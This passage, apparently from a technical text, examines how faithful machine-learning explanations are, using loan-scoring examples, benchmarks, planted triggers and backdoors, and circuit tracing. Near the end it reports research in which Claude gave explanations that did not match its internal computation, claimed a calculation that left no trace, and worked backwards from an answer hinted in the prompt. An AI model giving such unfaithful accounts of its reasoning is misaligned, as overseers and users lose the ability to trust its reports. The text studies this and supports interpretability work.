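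Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out how many runs a general check needs, assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs. With ten inputs, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. With one input, their formula gives a 92% chance after five runs.

### A bar for an input that makes no difference

Shapley values can also seem to pick out the wrong input even when the whole model is known. In 2024 Huang and Marques-Silva described models with yes-or-no inputs in which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. A set is minimal if leaving out any of its inputs breaks the guarantee.

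This can happen in a small loan model. Everyone with a late payment scores 50. People without one score 40 if they have a long credit history and 80 if they have a short one. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 55. An applicant with a late payment and a long history scores 50, and the lender refuses the loan. The late payment alone guarantees that score, so the length of the credit history doesn't affect it.

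If the late payment is added to the Shapley calculation first, the expected score falls from 55 to 50. If it is added after the history, the expected score rises from 45 to 50. These changes average 0. The history changes the expected score by −10 if added first and by 0 if added second, which averages −5. The display would therefore show 0 for the late payment and −5 for the history. Yet without the late payment the applicant would score 40 and get the loan, while a different history would leave the score at 50.

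Defenders of Shapley values can reply that relevance concerns which facts guarantee the score, while Shapley values measure how the applicant's facts move the expected score away from the population average. Learning only that someone has a long history does lower the expected score. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, since 0 and −5 are the correct Shapley values, but it is less help to a lender who prints them as reasons for a refusal, because an applicant would take the zero to mean that the late payment didn't matter.

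Here the designer can change the baseline. If the baseline is someone with a long history and no late payment, the applicant gets +10 for the late payment and 0 for the history. The designer could also replace the contributions with a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation gives the reader any information about the model's behaviour that the prediction did not. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that give this applicant this score. From these, they keep only the models that would also produce this explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step can rule out some combination of scores for a random sample of other cases.

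In the income example, an applicant who knows only the score of 50 can't rule out any scores at the other four levels. The +10 bar shows that those four scores add up to 150, so they can't all be 20, for example. The bar is therefore informative, even though it doesn't reveal the score at level 4. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

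The bar passes this test only because the model has five possible scores to fill in. If the inputs can take any value and the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, the tree can put each person in a random sample into a separate tiny region and give them any score. It can then adjust its scores elsewhere to keep the applicant's SHAP values the same, so those values don't rule out any combination of scores for the sample. The same is true of additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. Their SHAP values match the terms exactly, but the reader still can't use them to learn anything for certain about anyone else's score.

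The table gives the main results. An anchor is a rule, such as "more than three late payments", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Smooth functions whose slope is limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP values | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
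| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | None of the trees studied | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Limited depth helps because a shallow tree has few compartments. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight, and the applicant takes up one. Before seeing a counterfactual, the reader has to allow for a tree that gives any scores at all to seven other people. The counterfactual takes up another compartment, which reduces that number to six. The closest counterfactual helps in a different way, by guaranteeing that everyone nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. A counterfactual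 found by an ordinary search doesn't guarantee this.

Günther and colleagues prove that if explanations of these kinds are uninformative on their own, combining any finite number of them is also uninformative, provided that anchors do not overlap. Their standard is demanding because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Training produces some models far more often than others, so a reader who knew which models were likely could learn from an explanation that ruled nothing out. Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for tasks such as finding bugs.

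A designer can avoid these results by limiting the model and telling the reader the limit. Readers who don't know the limit still have to allow for more complicated models. For example, a lender could state that a $1,000 change in income never moves the score by more than 1 point. If a counterfactual with a higher income scores 40, the applicant knows that an income $5,000 below it would still score at least 35, which is enough for approval if the cutoff is 35 or lower.

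### Rankings that change with retraining

Many models start training from random settings, so a lender that trains the same model twice on the same data can get different results. This is a problem for ranked reasons when two inputs carry much the same information, because one version may rely more on income and the other on the debt-to-income ratio, even though both predict equally well.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs by their importance across all customers can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's own contributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained version, and complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to contributions adding up.

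Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two inputs first, say income. Stability then requires it to put income first for both versions of the model. But the second version relies more on the debt ratio than on income, so a faithful ranking of that version must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. Starting with the debt ratio leads to the same contradiction with the first version. If the inputs are fully interchangeable and training favours neither, each ranks first in half of training runs, so two runs disagree half the time.

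Caraker and colleagues found unstable input rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a set of breast cancer records, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of pairs of models. Another two inputs, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped places only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. Some of the measured instability arose because the experiment also changed the test cases with each training run. When the test cases stayed the same, the share of input pairs that swapped places more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%.

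Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average each input's importance across them, and report a tie when inputs are too close to separate. With 25 models, the order within groups of similar inputs changed less than 1% of the time in one simulation and 3–4% in another. The order of the two tumour measurements still changed 30% of the time. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 different models would be the same. The paper's formula suggests that about 120 models are needed to reduce the rate for the tumour measurements to 5%.

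### Whether an average explains the model that decided

The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the model that made the decision. Suppose that in the earlier population, where late payments and high balances always occur together, half the training runs produce the model that uses only late payments and half produce the one that uses only the balance. Averaging their interventional contributions gives each input 10 points. If the lender uses the late-payment model, paying off the balance would not lower the score, even though the averaged display gives the balance 10 points.

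For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own contributions, with a warning that their order is unstable. For loan refusals, they suggest a notice that names the tied inputs jointly. In this example, such a notice would mislead an applicant who wants to know what to fix, because the applicant needs a faithful account of one model and has little use for a ranking that would stay the same after retraining.

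A lender can resolve the conflict by also making its decisions with the average of the models. The Shapley values of an averaged score are the averages of each model's Shapley values, so the display would then be exact. In the example, the averaged model uses both inputs equally, so paying off the balance would lower the score. This works for signed contributions to a single decision, whereas Caraker and colleagues average the sizes of contributions across customers.

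The theorem also assumes that training can produce either order. A designer could avoid this by removing one of the two inputs, or by using a training procedure that always favors income over the debt ratio. Always favoring the same input makes the ranking repeatable, but the choice between the two is still arbitrary.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

Some applicants want to prove that a refusal was a mistake rather than find out how to change it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what evidence would prove a refusal was mistaken. They judge lenders by the lenders' own standards. A refusal is wrong in the strongest sense if the applicant would have repaid, and in a weaker sense if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender used, was above the lender's threshold.

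People who contest a decision often combine an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known set of German loan records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make someone a better risk, so the model must be wrong about at least one of the two loans. But the mistake might be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

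The proof that this gap is general uses a model with one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true chance of repayment is x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while another at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can rightly complain that the lender treated two very similar people differently, but the mistake was approving the second, since neither has a true chance above 0.5.

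A LIME explanation can establish even less. At x = 0.6 the model's estimate is 0.8 and falls as x rises, when it should rise. The estimate is wrong, but the approval is correct because the true chance, 0.6, is above the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a counterfactual or an anchor conflicts with a correct rule of thumb, and the conflict is close enough to the case, some decision near the case must be wrong. If a LIME explanation conflicts with such a rule and fits the model closely enough, it shows only that some nearby estimate is wrong. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither kind of conflict is enough to overturn a particular decision.

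An odd explanation can still be a good reason to distrust the model. The German decision tree classified 68% of test applicants correctly, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. A tree with three levels classified 73% correctly. In this case, the kind of limit that makes explanations informative also improved accuracy.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about this applicant. The lender therefore needs some other reason to prefer its own model's answer, though the disagreement doesn't prove that answer wrong.

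An error in the applicant's record, such as the late payments that belonged to someone else with the same name, gives a more direct argument against a refusal. If the model approves the application when rerun with the correct record, the lender could defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this argument, applicants must be able to see the recorded inputs and rerun the model with different ones.

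People can also supply facts that the model didn't use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software could show drafts and notes. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible. This is true when the threshold is 50%, but it can fail with a stricter one. Suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 90%, and 100 applicants each have a 91% chance. The lender approves them all and expects 9 mistakes. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 82% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, 41 of whom would be expected to repay, so the expected number of mistakes rises from 9 to 41. The evidence still helps the lender, because a 90% threshold implies that an unpaid loan costs nine times as much as a lost customer.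 If a lost customer costs 1, the expected cost of the mistakes falls from 81 to 41.

The negative results assume that the applicant has only an explanation and a rule of thumb. A designer can also give the applicant the recorded inputs, a way to rerun the model, and the share of equally good models that would have made a different decision.

### How much access an auditor needs

A regulator or a consumer group could collect explanations from many people and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied this kind of audit in *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard* (2024). The auditor sees decisions and explanations but cannot look inside the model. If an explanation makes a claim about similar cases, the auditor can test it only with other cases that the claim covers.

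Cases that test an explanation become very rare as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an explanation covers a fifth of the range of each input, and the inputs are independent and evenly spread. It covers 20% of cases when there is one input, but only about one in ten million when there are ten. An auditor sampling at random would then need about ten million cases to expect one that tests the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that an audit can require an impractical number of cases when a model has many inputs.

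The designer can make audits easier by using explanations that cover more cases, or by letting the auditor choose which cases to run. An auditor who can choose doesn't have to wait for a similar applicant, and software can handle 20,000 runs. Checking the bars themselves also requires the baseline records.

An auditor who wants to know whether a ranking would stay the same after retraining has to train more models. Caraker and colleagues prove that the minimum number grows with the square of the ratio of the random variation to the true difference in importance, so halving the difference quadruples the number. They also argue that an audit of one model for indirect discrimination is no better than a coin toss when a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is nearly interchangeable with a legitimate input such as income. They are right to warn against judging all the models a lender might train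 from one model, but an audit can still correctly find that the model in use relies on postcodes. That finding matters to the people the model refused, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on income.

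## Tests on models whose true reasons are known

Even with unlimited runs of a model, an auditor has no list of its true reasons to compare with the displayed explanation. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models whose reasons they have partly fixed in advance. They build the network by hand, scramble it, or train it to rely on something they planted in the data. When they can't fix the reasons, they remove the inputs a method ranks highest or compare several methods.

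### Networks built by hand

Researchers know most about a network when they have chosen its weights themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each do one simple thing and measured how far the results of common explanation methods were from the inputs' expected contributions. The table gives the average squared error for three of the networks.

| Method | Weighted sum | One input cancels another | A category changes an input's weight |
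|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value, random orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |

All four methods handle a weighted sum, but they have more trouble with cancellation, where one input removes the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In the hand-built network, cancellation pushes the internal gradients to zero, so integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to both inputs.

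KernelSHAP did worst in that test and the random-order method did best, although both estimate the same Shapley values. Lee and colleagues blame the weighted sum that KernelSHAP fits, but too few runs of the model seems a likelier explanation. With enough runs, that fit gives the exact Shapley values, and a network with 20 inputs needs many runs. If so, a developer could get a bad display from a sound method by leaving the number of runs too low.

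Some of the errors in the last column may reflect a difference in convention rather than a mistake. The benchmark calculates its expected contributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and a method that divides a joint effect among inputs differently scores lower.

The benchmark also exposed a software fault that a contribution display would not have revealed to users. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, should assign zero contribution to inputs that don't affect the prediction. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on a network with such inputs. The error fell to zero after Lee and colleagues applied a normalisation step where the original DeepLIFT paper recommends it.

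### Scrambling the model

An older test works without a known correct explanation. Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so the explanation should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this to image networks one layer at a time, starting from the output. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers, both changed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network.

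Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, which carry the outline into the map. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the contributions, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So a heat map that shows only the strength of each contribution could look convincing for a network that has learned nothing, while one that also shows direction would at least change.

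In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits.

One test checks whether a method's explanations change when the model's weights do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of test the bare minimum for an explanation method. Failing it is serious, but passing is weak evidence, since a program that turned the weights into arbitrary patterns would also pass. Researchers sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the weights did and takes this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions, but the result shows only that the maps depend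 on the weights.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test whether a method points to the right input by training a model to rely on a feature they added themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and dog photos. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the answer it was paired with in training. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which adding the feature switched fewer than 10% of images.

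They then scored each heat map's similarity to an ideal map with only the tag lit up, where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) scored 0.65 to 0.67, which is moderate similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The bigger problem was false alarms. The three methods still scored 0.46 to 0.56 on the same tagged X-rays with the normal network, which ignored the tag. For the dog photos, the gradient scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

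Computing these scores also requires an image with the tag in it. To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut, the researchers compared the two networks' maps for untagged X-rays. For every method except Guided Backprop, the maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer with one faulty network has no normal one to compare it with, and the difference doesn't identify the tag as the cause, since the tag isn't in these images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, but it also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut.

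Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for the network with the shortcut was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about shortcuts. It fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV tests a network's dependence on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the right one.

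In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers of the kind an attacker might use. One trigger, a smiley-face patch, made a network label photos "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They gave 16 contribution methods photos that contained a trigger patch and measured how well each heat map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector, though LIME and a few others did modestly better than the detector on average. Occlusion's success may depend on the patch, which was 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. The method is known to struggle with very small or large features and with several features that act together.

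### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

Researchers can test ordinary models by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. For images, this is called deletion, and the reverse, adding the top pixels to a blank image, is called insertion. For text, the usual names, according to Sarpong and Commey, are comprehensiveness for the drop when the top words are removed and sufficiency for the drop when only those words remain. Shanklin and colleagues proved that some scores, including these two, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

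The main objection is that a photo with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. A network classified 76.68% of normal photos correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on photos with 90% of the pixels missing classified 63.53% of such photos correctly, which shows that most of the information was still there and the first network couldn't use it.

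They therefore proposed retraining the network after each round of removal. On made-up data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information, the test without retraining made even the worst possible ranking look good, because accuracy fell quickly whatever they removed. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the useful inputs. They then tested 18 versions of explanation methods on three collections of photos, training five networks for every condition. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Guided Backprop or integrated gradients reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, reduced it far more than random removal.

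After retraining, the test no longer examines the model that made the decision. The lender's model, for example, uses only late payments. If late payments and high balances always occur together, a model retrained without late payments can predict just as well from the balance. The test would then wrongly suggest that late payments were unimportant to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the test as a better guide to the key features of the dataset than to a particular model.

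Maps can also score better without containing more information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that processing finished heat maps without using the model or the data often raised their scores. They traced the effect to a bias toward blurry maps, and found the same pattern in a later variant of the test. This bias may partly explain VarGrad's success, since its maps tended to remove whole objects.

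### Choosing what to put in the gap

If the model isn't retrained, the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared over 15 explanation methods on the same image network and found that their ranking in the deletion test changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was black, an average colour, noise or shuffled pixels. The paper proved that this happens even when the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. For such a model, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods if the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient is best if the test adds random noise instead.

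The first lender's model shows why. It adds 4 points for each late payment and 1 point for each tenth of the card limit in use. Suppose an applicant has one late payment and uses 90% of the limit. Setting late payments to zero lowers the score by 4 and setting card use to zero lowers it by 9, so card use should rank first. But if the test changes each input by one unit, the score changes by 4 for late payments and only 1 for card use, so the ranking reverses. Both rankings are correct for the type of change tested.

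Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, because the test starts from a blank image. A method could therefore score well by making the image look normal again as quickly as possible. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer at zero. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

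Another repair is to train the model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of removing inputs and the model was trained on inputs with such gaps. A lender could do this by leaving random fields blank during training. This seems the cleanest solution for a new system, because the model learns what a blank field means. It doesn't help with a model already in use unless the lender replaces it.

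Neither repair prevents a method from resembling the test too closely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that sets inputs to zero should in theory be unbeatable on a test that measures how much the probability changes when inputs are set to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on the deletion and insertion scores. That is reasonable if the user wants to know those scores, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

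Researchers can also change features inside a network and measure the effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of 116 internal features with their measured effects. The ranking correlated at under 0.3 with the size of the effects and close to zero with their direction.

### When methods disagree

Many developers skip these tests and run several explanation methods to see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

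The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time in their lists of the top 11 words. On photos, agreement was higher between methods that scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP) than between methods that scored single pixels (0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad).

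Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things, as with the applicant who had one late payment. The way people choose between them is a problem, though. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 participants compared pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, so it can hide the surprising behaviour that a developer needs to find. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

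Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their explanations match what the model computed. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the defendants' data, but SmoothGrad is an average of the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods part of a model's training, so a developer can adjust how much the methods agree.

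### Training a model to give better explanations

If a display shows that a model relies on the wrong thing, a developer might try to train the model until the display looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested this approach, called explanation-guided learning, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the right answer 95% of the time.

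The researchers compared two ways of guiding a network towards the clothes. One changed the training images, for example by adding copies that showed only the clothes. The other used the original images and penalised the network when its heat map highlighted anything else. They then measured accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer, the share of the heat map that fell on the clothes, and fidelity, which they assessed with a removal test.

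Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while penalising the heat map raised it by at most 1.6. Penalising the heat map increased plausibility, the share of the heat map on the clothes, by up to 14 points on average, and changing the images increased it by less. The penalty therefore improved the heat map much more than the network's behaviour.

Fidelity did not consistently rise with accuracy or plausibility. With the strongest background shortcut, training on the clothes alone made one network more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, but the fidelity of all six explanation methods fell. With the coloured square, combining both approaches improved accuracy and plausibility in one case, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat map had shifted towards the clothes more than the network's reliance on them had. The original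 map may have been more faithful because it highlighted the square, which the network was using.

The fidelity score replaces pixels with average values, so the objection about unfamiliar images also applies here. Using random noise instead gave similar conclusions, so the result is less likely to be due to the choice of average values. The practical lesson doesn't depend much on that score. A developer who wants to know whether a network has stopped using a shortcut should change the shortcut and see whether the answers change, rather than look at the heat map.

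### From planted shortcuts to unknown ones

Casper and colleagues warn that finding their planted triggers may be far easier than real debugging, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. In a language-model test that suggests how much this could matter, Lee and colleagues trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the credit each method gave to that word.

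| Method | Version that responds more reliably | Version that keeps more of its other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value, random orders | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

A developer who tested only the first version would conclude that removing words one at a time works perfectly. Some of the fall in the second column may be correct, since the word influenced that model less. But a real shortcut will often have only partial influence too, and a developer would be unlikely to notice it from these scores.

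The researchers also knew where to look, whereas real shortcuts may be spread across many inputs, like the blur and the tint, or may be missing from the cases a developer inspects. Casper and colleagues gave people computer-generated images meant to reveal a trigger, rather than photos that contained it. No single tool helped more than half of them pick the right trigger from eight options.

A lender can make the test more realistic by running it on the kind of model it uses. It could add an invented field to its records, such as a branch code, that predicts repayment only slightly better than chance. It would train one model with the code linked to repayment and another with the codes shuffled, then change the codes and rerun both models to confirm that only the first uses them. If the explanation shows a noticeable bar for the branch code in the first model and almost none in the second,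 the method can detect a weak shortcut of that type without raising a false alarm. The lender would need a separate test for shortcuts spread over several fields, because a method that detects a single branch code could still miss a combination of postcode, employer and time of application.

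## Comparing the displayed reason with the network's internal steps

Changing the inputs shows which facts affect a score, but two models can calculate the same scores in different ways. An auditor with access to the network's internals can examine the calculation itself by finding where the network represents the concept named in the displayed reason, changing that representation, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the reason is accurate.

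### Testing one reason for a refusal

Suppose a lender's neural network reads an applicant's whole file as text, and the screen gives "recent late payments" as the reason for a refusal. While processing the file, the network calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose only two of them are relevant. One is 1 if the file mentions late payments, the other is 1 if the applicant's postcode has a high default rate, and the network's last step is:

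Risk = 30 + 0 × late payments + 30 × postcode

This applicant has both, so the score is 60, above the lender's refusal threshold of 50.

The auditor, who doesn't know this formula, might start with probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a concept from the activations. Given 1,000 files, half with late payments, the classifier would learn to identify the late payers perfectly. That shows the network has the information, but the formula multiplies it by zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes likewise found information that the model never used, and others in which they recovered information from randomised representations.

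Activation patching tests whether the output depends on information the network has encoded. The auditor replaces one activation with its value from another person's file and runs the rest of the network. The score stays at 60 when the late-payment activation comes from someone who always paid on time, but falls to 30 when the postcode activation comes from someone in a low-default area. The displayed reason is therefore wrong, even though the late payments were real and the network had encoded them.

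In a real network, a single activation rarely represents just one concept, so auditors often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise. The auditor names a feature by looking at the cases that activate it most, then removes it to see how the output changes. The removal is essential because the autoencoder's training doesn't ensure that its features match the steps the network uses. Autoencoders that start from different random settings even produce different features.

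In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) carried out both halves of the test on a small language model that answers questions about mobile networks, such as when to hand a phone over to another cell. They turned conditions from the technical standards into short programs that label each case true or false, then looked for features that were more active when a condition held. In each of the eight models they compared, about half of the features matched at least one condition. Two of those models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so finding these matches did not show that a model could use the conditions.

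Removing the matched features from the main model cut its accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0%, while removing the same number of random features changed it by less than two points. The random features serve as a control because removing many features at once harms almost any model. A stricter control would use random features that were as active as the matched ones, since removing an inactive feature has no effect.

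In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on a medical answer from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Features for pre-eclampsia were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed them, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease, which the model had also represented as a diagnosis. This is good evidence that the stated reason was faithful, at least in this textbook case.

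### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same project found a stated reason that did not match the network's internal steps. The researchers used circuit tracing, which trains a substitute for part of the network, built from features that people can try to name. For a single prompt, the method calculates how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer, and draws the result as a graph. The researchers group similar features by hand, then suppress whole groups in the original model to check the graph.

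For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed parallel paths. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. Another computed only the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gave a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The suppression tests mostly supported this account. With the features for the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. With the features for the final 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although the same pattern would give 92. The last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to a year ending in 9. Swapping the "6 + 9" features for "9 + 9" ones changed the predicted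 year from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They had found that 6 + 9 did supply the final 5, but that the tens digit came from the rough estimate, not from a carried 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, its explanations could easily differ from its calculations, and a user who saw a correct answer with a sensible explanation would not be able to tell.

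Other models may add differently from Claude. Attention heads move information between positions in the text a language model is processing. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a few heads that control the carry, with different heads for carries of different lengths. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by a method that resembles turning a clock's hands. The schoolbook explanation might be closer to the truth for one model than for another, so evidence about Claude doesn't establish what a different model did.

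Circuit tracing can also help show which of a model's written steps it actually carried out. When Claude described finding the square root of 64 as a step towards the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for that step. But it found no sign of a calculation when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

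Finding no sign of a step is weaker evidence than changing a step and seeing the answer change. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours. The method also does not explain why attention heads attend to some parts of the prompt and not others. In one multiple-choice example, the model correctly chose B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed the model copying the letter beside the right answer, but not how it had recognised that answer as right.

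### What changing one part at a time can miss

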